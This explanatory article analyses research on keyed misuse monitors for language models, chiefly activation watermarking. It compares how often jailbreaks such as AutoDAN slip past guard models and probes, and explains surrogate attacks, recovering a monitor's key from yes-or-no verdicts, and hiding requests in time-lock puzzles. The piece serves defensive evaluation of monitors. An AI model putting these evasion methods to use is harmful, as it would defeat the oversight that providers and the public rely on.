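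All these figures also depend on automated labels, a limitation that Aremu and colleagues acknowledge. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard helped label the responses, and it had also marked where the harm began in the training data. If the labellers miss a harmful response, it is left out of the evasion rate.

### Attacks prepared on a surrogate

For the second round, the researchers changed AutoDAN to also reward prompts that evaded a surrogate of the monitor. The surrogate for the two guard models was a smaller, 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard. The surrogate for ActProbe was another probe that they trained independently, and the one for activation watermarking was a watermarked model with a different key.

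| Monitor | AutoDAN, ignoring the monitor | AutoDAN, using a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | 88% | 79% |
| ActProbe | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermarking | 68% | 37% |

The 37% evasion rate is an average over pairs of different keys, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. It is less than half the rate for Qwen3Guard, the next-best monitor. If anything, the comparison favors the guard models, because an attacker could have downloaded the exact 8-billion-parameter guard instead of relying on a smaller related model.

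The ActProbe result is good evidence for the idea behind the method. Hiding a probe's weights wouldn't have helped much, since training a second probe was enough to raise the evasion rate from 75% to 93%. Both probes presumably learned much the same direction in the model.

The drop from 68% to 37% for activation watermarking is harder to interpret. Aremu and colleagues explain it by saying that evading one random key does not transfer to another. That would explain why a surrogate doesn't help the attacker, but not why it makes the attack so much worse. Let m again be the share of keys whose monitors miss a given response. Without a surrogate, the evasion rate is the average of m, written E[m]. If the attacker keeps only the responses that one surrogate misses, each response survives with probability m, and the evasion rate becomes

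E[m²] / E[m]

This equals E[m] when all the responses have the same m and is larger otherwise. So on average, filtering with a surrogate either helps or makes no difference.

The two rounds probably produced rather different sets of responses, since the searches rewarded different things. The guard models' evasion rates also fell in the second round, which supports this. The 37% is therefore a fair basis for comparing the four monitors under one particular attack, but it isn't the evasion rate a provider should plan for, because an attacker who knows about the watermark can still run the ordinary version of AutoDAN, which evaded it 68% of the time.

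All of this concerns no-box access, and Aremu and colleagues accept that even there, stronger attacks than theirs may exist.

### Transfer from one key to another

The 37% figure is an average across pairs of keys. For each key, the researchers collected prompts that produced a harmful response and evaded the monitor with that key. They then tested those prompts against the monitors with the other keys. They evaluated each key on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts.

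When the two keys differed, the evasion rate ranged from 24% to 59%. When they were the same, it was 100%, because the researchers had already discarded every prompt that failed against that key. The 100% figure therefore doesn't measure what an attacker with the real key could achieve. It also doesn't reflect how long the search took or how many requests it failed on.

The spread from 24% to 59% matters because an individual provider has only one key, so its result could be far from the average. At the top of the range, more than half of the attacker's prompts got through. The use of only 200 harmless prompts is also a weakness, because a 1% false-positive rate then means two false alarms, and one more or fewer would change the measured rate by half a percentage point.

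Aremu and colleagues think the remaining transfer comes from responses that produce a weak signal under any key. This fits with the method's reliance on shared labels, and with the finding that Magika still made many of the same mistakes when retrained with a new seed.

### Searching against four keys at once

If some responses give a weak signal under every key, a determined attacker will use several surrogates to look for them. In the earlier invented example, using four surrogates raised the evasion rate from 18% to about 90%.

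Aremu and colleagues tried this with four keys. Out of 1,000 candidate prompts, 16 produced a harmful response that all four monitors missed. They then tested those 16 on a monitor with a fifth key, and six evaded it. This 37.5% evasion rate almost exactly matched the average for a single surrogate, so they found no evidence that the extra keys helped.

However, sixteen prompts is a very small sample, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 18% to 61%. This rules out a rate like the 90% in the invented example, at least for the prompts this search found, but it doesn't rule out an increase from 37% to 55%, which would mean that the attacker would usually succeed. Estimating a rate of this size to within 5 percentage points would take about 360 prompts. If 1.6% of candidates pass the filter, as they did here, the researchers would need to start with about 22,500 candidates.

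The number that passed gives a second, weaker clue. If each key independently missed 37% of responses, 0.37⁴, or 1.9%, would evade all four, which is close to the observed 1.6%. But the 37% comes from prompts that had already evaded one key, and the calculation needs the rate for unfiltered candidates, including those that got no harmful response. The researchers also warn that the keys' misses may not be independent.

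The paper also reports an end-to-end success rate of 0.6%, since six of the original 1,000 candidates evaded the fifth monitor. This understates the attack, because the attacker would discard 984 candidates on their own computer and send the provider only the remaining 16, six of which would succeed.

### Attackers with the wrong language model

Those attackers had a copy of the right base model. Aremu and colleagues also tested attacks prepared without one. They developed these attacks on a watermarked version of another open model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, then sent them unchanged to the watermarked Qwen model and to an ordinary Qwen model without a monitor. These percentages are shares of all prompts sent, including those the model refused, so they are not evasion rates.

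| Attack | Harmful response from unmonitored Qwen | Harmful response that the watermark missed |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken | 19.3% | 4.6% |
| DeepInception | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| Multilingual | 24.2% | 13.2% |
| AutoDAN | 31.7% | 0.5% |

Very little got through for three of the attacks, but with translation, more than half of the successful attacks still did. Translated requests had been the easiest type for the watermark to catch in the first round, and the researchers don't explain the reversal.

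The two columns also come from different models. Fine-tuning may have made the watermarked Qwen more or less willing to answer, so some of the difference may not be due to the monitor. Even so, the AutoDAN result suggests that the method's intended users, providers serving a model that anyone can download, would be much less safe than a provider with a private base model.

### The cost to the language model

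Unlike guard models and probes, activation watermarking changes the language model itself, making it slightly worse. Aremu and colleagues ran seven standard tests on the original model and on watermarked versions trained with ten random seeds.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Original | Watermarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 76.5% | 75.1% |
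| MMLU-Pro | Difficult exam questions | 43.0% | 42.7% |
| TruthfulQA | Resisting common misconceptions | 64.8% | 64.2% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 76.6% | 74.9% |
| MATH-Hard | Competition mathematics | 49.6% | 48.3% |
| HumanEval | Writing code | 82.3% | 80.1% |

The average loss is about one percentage point, with the largest drop in coding. Some of this loss is hard to distinguish from chance. On GSM8K, for example, the standard deviation between seeds was 1.8 points, slightly more than the drop. Still, six of the seven scores fell. A company that competes on coding ability might well refuse to give up two points of it for a monitor. The researchers leave that decision to providers and add that public benchmarks may miss things that millions of users would notice.

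In return, the monitor, like a probe, takes very little compute to run. Comparing an activation with the key takes a few thousand multiplications, whereas generating a token takes billions.

The method also worked on Qwen2.5-14B, where the instruction-following score stayed at 82%, and on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo (12 billion parameters). These tests covered only attacks not designed to evade the monitor. The evidence on transfer between keys comes only from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is far smaller than the models large providers sell.

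### Telling one policy from another

A monitor with several directions could identify which rule a response broke, whereas a single direction can show only whether it broke the policy. The distinction matters because a provider might want to treat help with a biological weapon differently from spam. Several directions can be used together because a high-dimensional space has room for many that are nearly perpendicular to one another. For twenty random directions in 3,584 dimensions, the chance that at least one of the 190 pairs is more than 5° from perpendicular is less than 1 in 10,000.

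Aremu and colleagues tested the idea with 20 fictional people. They gave each one a biography and a secret, a random string similar to a password, and trained the model to memorise them. They also assigned each person a separate direction in the model's activation space. Training pushed the activations towards a person's direction when the model revealed that person's details, and away from all 20 directions when it revealed nobody's. An ordinary next-token training loss replaced the KL term in this version, because no frozen copy of the model had been trained on the new facts.

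When a response disclosed someone's information, the monitor compared the activations with all 20 directions and identified the person whose direction scored highest. It was right 80% of the time, versus 5% for random guessing.

Naming the highest scorer always produces a name, even if the response disclosed nothing, so the researchers also tested whether the monitor could detect that a disclosure had occurred. With a separate threshold for each person, it caught 80% of disclosures on average at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 (the paper's introduction gives 1 in 1,000). For each person's detector, the test used 11,900 prompts that should not have triggered it, of which 10,000 were harmless and 1,900 were about the other people. A rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore corresponds to about one false alarm, so the estimate is very rough.

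The 20 "policies" in the paper's test are 20 invented people, who are easier to tell apart than 20 real policies. Each secret belongs to exactly one person, whereas a request for software that steals bank details could break rules against both cyberattacks and fraud. The researchers acknowledge that they tested attribution only on synthetic data.

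## How much protection a secret key adds

A standard 128-bit cipher key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, and no known attack is much faster than trying them one by one. The seed for an activation watermark could be just as long, but the monitor's strength depends on how often an attack prepared against one key also works against another.

### Evasion rates in bits

Cryptographers measure protection in bits, where each extra bit halves the attacker's chance of success. An attempt that succeeds with probability ε therefore faces −log₂ ε bits of protection. Aremu and colleagues don't describe their watermark this way, but their figures are easy to convert. When they prepared attacks on a monitor with one key and used them against a monitor with another, 37% got through on average, and

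−log₂ 0.37 ≈ 1.4

So the watermark gives about 1.4 bits of protection per attempt, compared with 128 bits for the cipher key. For individual pairs of keys, the rate ranged from 24% to 59%, which corresponds to 2.1 and 0.8 bits respectively.

With so few bits, a handful of attempts is enough. The chance that at least one of five independent attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.37)⁵ ≈ 0.90

Five guesses at a 128-bit key succeed with probability 1.5 × 10⁻³⁸.

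The attempts have to be independent. Five rewordings of one request may well share whatever made the monitor catch the first, so the attacker needs five different approaches. The attacker must also be able to continue after being flagged, either by opening new accounts or because the provider reacts slowly.

The comparison with a cipher is a bit harsh, because an attacker can test cipher keys on their own computer, whereas every attempt on a monitor goes through the provider. A bank card's PIN is a closer match. A four-digit PIN has only 13.3 bits, but the bank blocks the card after three wrong guesses, so a thief has a 0.03% chance of guessing it. A secret can be short if attempts are limited, but the watermark's is too short even with a limit of three, because at least one of three independent attempts succeeds 75% of the time.

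Running several keyed monitors at once would add bits of security, but it would also add false alarms. If the monitors' misses were independent, an attack that evaded one monitor 37% of the time would evade two 14% of the time, and it would take about 89 monitors to reach 128 bits. If each monitor independently flagged 1% of harmless uses, 89 of them together would flag 59%. The misses probably aren't independent, though, since all the monitors would learn from the same labels.

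### The attacker chooses the attack

The 37% figure is for attacks that used a surrogate. An informed attacker would choose ordinary AutoDAN, which evaded the watermark 68% of the time. DeepInception did almost as well, at 67%. The attacker could check that ordinary AutoDAN works better than the surrogate attack by training a few watermarked models with their own keys and trying both. The surrogate search took Aremu and colleagues only about 14 hours on one graphics card.

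At a 68% evasion rate, the watermark provides 0.56 bits of protection per attempt, and at least one of two independent attempts succeeds 90% of the time. A fair comparison should also use the other monitors' worst results. The last two columns below are calculated from the evasion rates, and the final one assumes independent attempts.

| Monitor | Most successful attack | Evasion rate | Bits per attempt | Average number of missed harmful responses before the first flag |
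|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | AutoDAN, ignoring the monitor | 90% | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3Guard | AutoDAN, ignoring the monitor | 88% | 0.18 | 7.3 |
| ActProbe | AutoDAN, using a surrogate | 93% | 0.10 | 13.3 |
| Activation watermarking | AutoDAN, ignoring the monitor | 68% | 0.56 | 2.1 |

The watermark is still the best of the four, and a provider would much rather catch an attacker after two harmful responses than after thirteen. But its lead over Qwen3Guard shrinks from 42 percentage points to 20. The paper's headline claim, that the watermark more than halves the evasion rate, holds only for the surrogate attack. The table also makes the two guard models look better than they are, because an attacker who searched against an exact copy of either one could bring the evasion rate close to 100%.

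Attackers can always ignore the monitor, so no key can push the evasion rate below what they achieve by doing so. At most, a key can make surrogates useless, which would have prevented ActProbe's evasion rate from rising from 75% to 93%. But a monitor that misses 68% of harmful responses when nobody is trying to evade it will miss at least 68% with any key. A provider that wants more protection has to make the monitor better at recognising harmful responses. If a monitor ordinarily missed 5% of them and its keys were perfectly independent, it would give 4.3 bits of protection per attempt, and an attacker would have a 23% chance of evading it at least once in five attempts.

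The evasion rate could be higher than 68%. An attacker could collect harmful responses with ordinary AutoDAN and keep only those that one surrogate misses. Suppose 50% of keys miss each response in one half of the collection and 86% miss each response in the other half, which averages 68%. Filtering with one surrogate would raise the evasion rate to 73%. Aremu and colleagues don't report trying this combination.

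### Retrying and reusing

These calculations assume that each attempt is new. If an attacker repeats a request, the outcome depends on whether the monitor draws fresh randomness each time or keeps a fixed key.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, show that fresh randomness helps anyone who can retry. They call this the "Nag Factor", a term from research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. Suppose a randomised classifier labels a manipulated image correctly with probability p on each try. If the attacker submits the image N times, the classifier gets it right every time with probability

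p^N

If a classifier draws fresh randomness for each try and catches an attack with probability p = 0.95, the chance that it catches every try is 36% after 20 tries and 8% after 50. If the designer instead draws the randomness once and reuses it, the classifier has the same average accuracy on a single try. But it then gives the same answer whenever it sees the same input, so resubmitting that input gains the attacker nothing.

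The researchers tested this on randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They then compared a version that drew new noise for every prediction with one that always used the same noise. As the number of tries grew, accuracy fell when the noise was new each time and stayed level when it was fixed. This held even when each prediction combined 100 noisy copies, as in the original defence.

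Fixing the noise might have made the classifier easier to fool in other ways, so Lucas and colleagues also ran white-box attacks on fixed and random versions of three defences. Fixing the noise made almost no difference for two of them, including randomised smoothing with at least five copies. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then cleans the image with an image-generating model. Its accuracy under attack fell from 88% with random noise to 67% with one fixed noise pattern, but rose to 83% when it alternated between two patterns and recovered fully with three.

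A monitor with a fixed key resembles the fixed-noise version, except that the provider keeps the noise secret. The key stops an attacker from succeeding by repeating the same response, but not by trying different ones. Suppose the monitor would miss a particular harmful response under 10% of keys. If it drew new randomness for each check, an attacker who got the model to produce that response 22 times would have a 90% chance of at least one miss. With a fixed key, the verdict is the same all 22 times. However, a language model often words its answer differently on each run, so resending a prompt may still produce a response that passes. An attacker could also try 22 different requests. If each is missed under 10% of keys and the misses are unrelated, the chance of at least one miss is again about 90%, even with a fixed key.

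The weakness of a fixed key is that attackers can reuse a success. A response that the monitor misses once will pass again until the provider changes the key, and if the attacker posts the prompt online, it will probably work for other people too. Fresh randomness makes reuse risky, because even a response that passes 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of passing 20 times in a row. The p^N argument, which favors attackers who need only one success, works against those who need every attempt to succeed.

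If the monitor uses fresh randomness, banning accounts at the first flag stops attackers from retrying over and over, because they lose an account with each failed attempt. If the key is fixed, bans mostly hurt attackers who are still looking for a prompt that works. At an evasion rate of 37%, they lose an average of 1.7 accounts before the first success, and at 68% they lose about 0.5. Once they have a working prompt, bans no longer affect them, because the monitor never flags it.

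False alarms also make it hard to ban people at the first flag. If a monitor has an independent 1% chance of flagging each harmless response, a harmless user who receives 100 responses has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. The provider must either have someone review each flag or wait for several flags before banning anyone. If it waits for three, an attacker who evades the monitor 68% of the time gets an average of 6.4 harmful responses past it before being banned.

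A provider can instead flag prompts without telling the user. Aremu and colleagues assume this, and point out that the attacker's chance of success per attempt then doesn't improve with practice, because the monitor gives no feedback. Silent flagging also makes a success against a fixed key harder to reuse, because an attacker who has tried five prompts doesn't know which ones the monitor missed, at least until bans begin to reveal it.

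At a 37% evasion rate, the chance that the monitor misses all of five independent harmful responses is only 0.7%, so the provider almost certainly has something to investigate. At a 68% evasion rate, the chance is 15%. The drawback is that the model has already answered, so an investigation comes too late to stop someone who wanted only one answer.

### Keyed image classifiers, 2018 to 2023

Before anyone built keyed monitors for language models, several research groups put secret keys into image classifiers. Attackers in this field make changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice but cause the classifier to mislabel it.

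Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, trained a classifier on images whose pixels were shuffled in a secret order (the key), then shuffled every new image the same way before classifying it. They cited Kerckhoffs and argued that the key gave the defender an "information advantage" over the attacker. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attacks caused errors on 92–100% of images with an ordinary classifier but only 9–18% with the keyed one.

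They also argued that the key should be at least as random as the image, which would make guessing it infeasible. The 784 pixels of an MNIST image can be arranged in about 10¹⁹³⁰ orders, so guessing the key is indeed infeasible. But they appear to have prepared the attacks on an ordinary classifier without shuffling. The result therefore shows only that attacks transferred poorly from unshuffled images to shuffled ones, not that they transfer poorly between keys.

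Shuffling also destroys much of the information a classifier needs. In *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues, 2019), the error rate on unattacked CIFAR-10 photographs rose from 21% to 47% with one secret shuffling order. Combining 25 classifiers with different keys lowered it to 39%. Attacks hardly raised these error rates, but a classifier that gets two photographs in five wrong is not very useful.

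AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, kept more of the picture intact by transforming it in small blocks. Their best version classified 92.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without an attack and 91.5% under one, which they presented as the first defence to stay so accurate under attack. They tried three transformations, and two of them make an unusually clean test of whether the number of keys matters. Bit Flipping inverts half the colour values in each block, and the key determines which half. FFX Encryption chooses half the values in the same way but replaces them with encrypted ones. If a block contains n values, both methods have

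n! / ((n/2)!)²

possible keys. The table shows how often one strong attack succeeded when the attacker had the trained classifier's weights but used a key of their own. The numbers of keys follow from the formula.

| Block size in pixels | Possible keys | Success against Bit Flipping | Success against FFX Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 924 | 9.6% | 1.8% |
| 4 × 4 | 3 × 10¹³ | 4.6% | 2.0% |
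| 8 × 8 | 4 × 10⁵⁶ | 84.3% | 1.4% |
| 16 × 16 | 4 × 10²²⁹ | 99.0% | 1.6% |

Bit Flipping did reasonably well with 924 keys, few enough to try by hand, but failed almost completely with more keys than there are atoms in the universe. FFX Encryption worked at every size, with the same number of keys each time.

The two methods also differed in how easily an attacker could find a usable key. At the 4 × 4 size, AprilPyone and Kiya imagined an attacker who had stolen the classifier's weights. This attacker started with a random key, swapped two of its entries, and kept the swap if the classifier became more accurate on a batch of 128 images. The attacker tested at most 11,280 of the 3 × 10¹³ possible keys. Attacks with the resulting key succeeded 78% of the time against Bit Flipping but only 3% against FFX Encryption. The attacker could improve a Bit Flipping key step by step because a partly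 correct key gave partly correct classifications, whereas with a well-designed cipher, a nearly correct key is no more useful than a completely wrong one.

Later adaptive attacks weakened even the better results. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) devised a new adaptive attack and used it to "completely invalidate" an existing keyed defence. Their own keyed defence withstood the usual attacks, but the new attack was more successful against it. The next year, AprilPyone (credited as MaungMaung) and Kiya conceded in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023) that carefully designed adaptive attacks could get past their earlier design.

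That paper proposed a replacement, which adapted a publicly available classifier to images shuffled with a secret key. Without an attack, it classified 72% of images correctly. Attacks prepared on a copy with a guessed key lowered this only to 71%, while attacks prepared on the public classifier, ignoring the key, lowered it to 65%. The simpler attack was also stronger against activation watermarking, where ordinary AutoDAN beat the version that used a surrogate. In both cases, a researcher who tested only the attack designed for the keyed system would have overestimated its security.

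But attacks that ignore the key aren't always stronger than attacks with a guessed key. The same three researchers built more keyed classifiers for *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023). When they retrained all 87 million of a classifier's parameters for each key, attacks with a guessed key were again mostly weaker. They also tried LoRA, which trains only 1.4 million added parameters. With the largest blocks, and therefore the most keys, the LoRA version was 79% accurate under attacks prepared on the public classifier but only 0.73% accurate under attacks with a guessed key.

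The researchers suspect that LoRA didn't fully teach the classifier the keyed transformation. If so, classifiers with different keys probably stayed very similar, and someone could use a copy with any key to predict the others' behavior well. Aremu and colleagues measured transfer only for watermarks made with their own fine-tuning method, so a provider that switched to a cheaper method would have to measure transfer again.

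### Prompts that no fast filter can catch

Better training might reduce transfer between keys, but there is a theoretical limit for prompt filters, which are monitors that read each request before the model answers it. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that there are language models that no efficient prompt filter can protect.

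The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. To make one, choose two large prime numbers, multiply them to get n, and pick a random number r. The solution is what remains after squaring r over and over, t times in all, and dividing by n:

r^(2^t) mod n

As far as anyone knows, a person who has only n must do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help. The puzzle's maker knows the two primes, p and q, and can shortcut the work by replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). For example, if p = 11, q = 23, r = 3 and t = 10, then n is 253, and squaring 3 ten times leaves a remainder of 26 after division by n. The shortcut replaces the exponent 1,024 with 144, and 3¹⁴⁴ also leaves 26. If t were a billion, the solver would need a billion squarings, but the maker's exponent would still be below 220.

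An attacker can use such a puzzle to hide a harmful request:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and encrypts the request with a key derived from its solution. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. A program that writes ordinary prompts normally makes random choices between possible next words. The attacker makes it use the disguised bits for those choices, so it produces a prompt that looks innocent.
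3. The model works out which bits led to that prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

A filter would have to solve the puzzle to distinguish this prompt from an innocent one, and it doesn't have time.

The theorem assumes that the puzzles are slow to solve, that innocent prompts are varied enough to carry the hidden bits, and that the filter is much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues consider the last assumption realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model would cost as much to run and would itself need checking. The least realistic assumption is that somebody has built the model to look for hidden puzzles. The researchers accept that this is contrived but note that attacks on cryptographic systems have often looked contrived at first. Jailbreaks that write a request in an encoding such as Base64 exploit a milder form of the gap between model and filter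 when the model can decode the text and a smaller filter can't.

Giving the filter a secret key doesn't help. The theorem covers every filter that runs fast enough, and a key only selects one of them. The provider's key also contains no information about the solution to the attacker's puzzle. If a keyed filter flags 1% of innocent prompts, it will flag almost exactly 1% of the disguised prompts and miss about 99%, whatever its key. The attacker doesn't need a surrogate, because the same prompts work against every key.

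Two related theorems cover a model that cooperates with attackers, either by sharing a secret key with them or by publishing a key they can use to encrypt requests. Giving the filter more time than the model doesn't solve the problem in those cases either, because the filter would have to break the encryption.

The prompt theorem doesn't rule out monitors that read responses. In the construction above, the model answers in plain text, so a guard model could recognise the answer as harmful. Ball and colleagues' separate theorem for output filters concerns responses whose harmfulness is hidden behind a puzzle, so that neither the model nor the filter can check it. Their example is a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients, which is very different from the cyberattack instructions that misuse monitors mostly look for.

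Monitors that read activations also fall outside the theorems, which assume that the filter has no access to the model's internals. Once the model has decrypted the request, it processes the request like any other, and a probe can read the resulting activations. The probe doesn't need time to solve the puzzle because the model has already solved it. Detection is therefore possible in principle, but the monitor still has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

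## What a monitor's behaviour reveals about its key

An attacker who can't guess a key may still be able to work it out by watching what the monitor does. Every decision that depends on the key reveals something about it, so no keyed monitor can fully meet Carlini and colleagues' condition that a secret be non-extractable. In practice, the key's security depends on how many decisions an attacker needs to see.

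### What users can observe

A refusal may reveal little about the monitor, because the language model also refuses many harmful requests by itself. If the provider words both kinds of refusal identically, the attacker has to work out whether the monitor or the model caused the refusal. This is easier when the model's weights are public, since the attacker can run a copy without the monitor and see whether it answers the same request.

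A monitor that scores every token can halt a response when the score crosses the threshold. This reveals more than a yes-or-no verdict because it shows the user roughly where the problem was. The verdict carries at most one bit of information, but a response that could stop at any of 500 places carries up to log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. The real figure is usually much lower because the attacker can often predict where the harmful part begins.

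Bans come later and cover many requests at once. Someone who loses an account after 50 requests can infer that the monitor flagged at least one of them, but not which one.

Delays can also be informative. In a cascade like Anthropic's, a first stage that uses little compute passes some exchanges to a second stage that uses more. If the user has to wait for the second stage, a slow answer suggests that the first stage gave the exchange a high score, even if the second stage then cleared it. The provider could hide this by delaying every answer, but then all its other users would have to wait longer too.

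*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who see only a system's final output from those who also see its scores. Scores help an attacker a great deal because they show whether a change to a request brought it closer to passing, even when the verdict stays the same. A provider has little reason to show users its monitor's scores, so an attacker will normally see only the verdicts.

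### Learning a boundary from yes-or-no answers

A monitor's verdicts alone can be enough to reveal its key. Suppose a monitor multiplies each of d numbers by a secret weight, adds up the results, and flags the input if the total exceeds a threshold. The simplest probes work this way, and activation watermarking uses a similar rule, in which the weights are the coordinates of a secret direction.

A monitor with two inputs, a and b, might flag whenever 3a + b is more than 6. An attacker who doesn't know this rule can set b to 0 and search for the value of a at which the verdict changes. Each test of the midpoint between a value that passes and one that is flagged halves the remaining range, so seven tests shrink it to less than 1% of its original width. The verdict changes at a = 2. Setting a to 0 and searching for b in the same way gives 6, so a must count three times as much as b. The attacker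 now knows the rule without having seen any weights or scores.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, extended this reasoning to any number of inputs, using spam filters as their example. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes. Lowd and Meek prove that the number of queries needed for each weight grows only with the logarithm of the precision required, and with the logarithm of how much the weights differ in size. Leaving that second factor aside, finding d weights to within an error e takes roughly

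d × log₂(1/e)

queries. No method can do much better with yes-or-no answers. Finding d weights to within 1% means picking one possibility out of about 100^d, and each answer can at best halve the number remaining.

For the Qwen model in the watermarking experiments, d is 3,584. The table applies the formula to a secret direction with that many weights, assuming the attacker can choose inputs freely. The first row is a random guess. In the second, the attacker gets one answer per weight, which is enough to show whether that weight is positive or negative.

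| What the attacker knows about each weight | Answers needed | Angle from the real key |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | about 90° |
| Whether it is positive or negative | 3,600 | about 37° |
| Its value to within 10% | 11,900 | at most 6° |
| Its value to within 1% | 23,800 | at most 0.6° |
| Its value to within 0.1% | 35,700 | at most 0.06° |

The key therefore becomes less secure gradually, as an attacker collects answers. An attacker with a third of the answers already has a much better surrogate key than they could hope to draw at random. A longer seed wouldn't slow them down, because it leaves d unchanged.

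Still, 24,000 queries is a lot to send to a provider that is looking for misuse. In a binary search, the monitor flags about half of the queries. If the provider bans each account at its third flag, an account lasts about six queries, so the attacker needs about 4,000 accounts. That would deter most individuals, though perhaps not a well-funded group.

The queries also tend to look alike, because the attacker keeps making small changes to the same few inputs. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) proposes using this similarity to defend neural networks against attackers who submit queries and inspect the results. The provider of a misuse monitor could likewise look for accounts that send many variations on one request.

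### Why prompts are harder to work with

The formula assumes that the attacker can set each input to any value, which Lowd and Meek call an idealisation. Users of a language model choose words, which the model turns into activations. If the model is private, the attacker doesn't know which activations a request produced. If it is public, the attacker can compute the original model's activations, but a watermarked model has different activations because the provider has fine-tuned it towards the secret direction.

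The watermark also scores the model's response, which the attacker controls only indirectly. The model may refuse, or word its answer differently the next time, so two requests that differ slightly can get very different scores. The true number of queries could be many times higher than 24,000, but Aremu and colleagues don't estimate it.

Words cause a further difficulty because an email either contains a word or doesn't, so an attacker can't try a midpoint. Lowd and Meek prove that, for linear filters with yes-or-no inputs like these, even deciding whether a particular word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a fast general method for it.

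An attacker can evade a filter without learning its whole rule. For the same kind of filter, Lowd and Meek give an efficient method for finding a message that gets through with at most twice the smallest possible number of changes. The difficulty of recovering a monitor's key is therefore a poor guide to the difficulty of evading it, because someone who needs one answer can stop at the first request that works.

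### Why a cipher doesn't have this problem

A block cipher scrambles a block of data, often 128 bits long, in a way that depends on the key. Cryptographers assume that attackers can choose blocks and see the complete scrambled results, which is far more than a monitor's users see. The usual requirement, stated in *Impossibility of Indifferentiable Iterated Blockciphers from 3 or Less Primitive Calls*, is that nobody with a limited number of queries can distinguish the cipher from a random permutation, a completely random pairing of inputs with outputs. The same paper notes that nobody has yet been able to build a provably secure block cipher, so confidence in real ciphers rests partly on failed attempts to break them.

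The outputs contain information about the key. With 128-bit blocks and a 128-bit key, two or three pairs of inputs and outputs will usually fit only one key. But the attacker has no practical way to use this information, because a nearly correct key doesn't help in finding the correct one.

A useful monitor cannot respond to small changes the way a good cipher does. Changing one bit of an input block changes about half of the cipher's output bits, whereas a monitor has to treat a reworded request much like the original. If moving a comma could reverse the verdict, the monitor would miss a lot of harm and interrupt many innocent people. Its scores therefore have to change gradually, which lets an attacker search step by step.

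Similarly, Nasr and colleagues don't consider a defence secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of graphics processors can beat it in a day. A key that withstands only some tens of thousands of well-chosen queries also fails that standard, although limits on accounts may still make it useful.

### KIDS, a keyed detector that leaked its key

Network security researchers tried secret keys long before anyone proposed them for language models. Some intrusion detectors learn what normal network traffic looks like and raise an alarm when traffic differs too much from it. Attackers respond by disguising attacks as normal traffic, which is called mimicry. Mrdovic and Perunicic (2008) proposed applying Kerckhoffs's principle to stop this. They added a key to a simple detector, and in their proof of concept the key prevented a mimicry attack.

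Their idea led to KIDS, the Keyed Intrusion Detection System, in 2010. KIDS splits the contents of network traffic into "words", and the key determines which characters separate them. For example, the string "abcabd" becomes "a", "ca" and "d" if the separator is "b", but "ab" and "abd" if it is "c". The detector learns which words are normal under its key. An attacker who doesn't know the key can't tell how KIDS will divide an attack, so can't easily make the pieces look normal.

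Five years later, *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* (2015) showed that finding the key was "extremely simple" for anyone who could send requests to KIDS and get feedback on them. The paper presents attacks for two settings and reports that they need only a small number of queries. It concludes that KIDS doesn't have the security properties claimed for it.

So few queries could be enough if an attacker can test each part of the key separately. KIDS treats each byte as a character, and a byte has 256 possible values. If any combination of these values can mark gaps, there are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, as many as the strongest ciphers in common use have. But the key only determines, for each value, whether it marks a gap. An attacker who can test the values one at a time therefore needs hundreds of tests, not 2²⁵⁶. A cipher prevents this by mixing all the bits of its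 key together so that nobody can test them separately.

Researchers later generalised KIDS into "keyed learning", in which the key may also select the training examples, the classifier's features, or the learning algorithm's settings. Keyed learning can have the same weakness. If a key switches each of 40 features on or off, it has about a trillion possible values, but an attacker who can vary one feature at a time may need only about 40 tests to recover it.

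Keyed learning can also fail without any probing, for much the same reason that a new seed gave Magika only limited protection. When training data is plentiful and the task is easy, classifiers with different keys learn nearly the same rule. To keep them different, the designer may have to withhold useful features or data, which makes the classifiers less accurate.

The 2015 paper ends with informal arguments about where the central idea of KIDS is and isn't suitable. If a classifier relies on a secret key, its designer has to test it against attackers who lack the key and also show that people can't obtain the key by using the classifier. Nobody has yet shown the latter for activation watermarking.

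### Detectors that put a secret in the model's context

Some detectors place their secret in a model's context, the text that the model reads before it responds. They protect against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in an email, web page or document in the hope that an AI assistant will follow them. These detectors aren't misuse monitors, because the attacker is usually a third party rather than the user, but they also depend on keeping something secret from the attacker.

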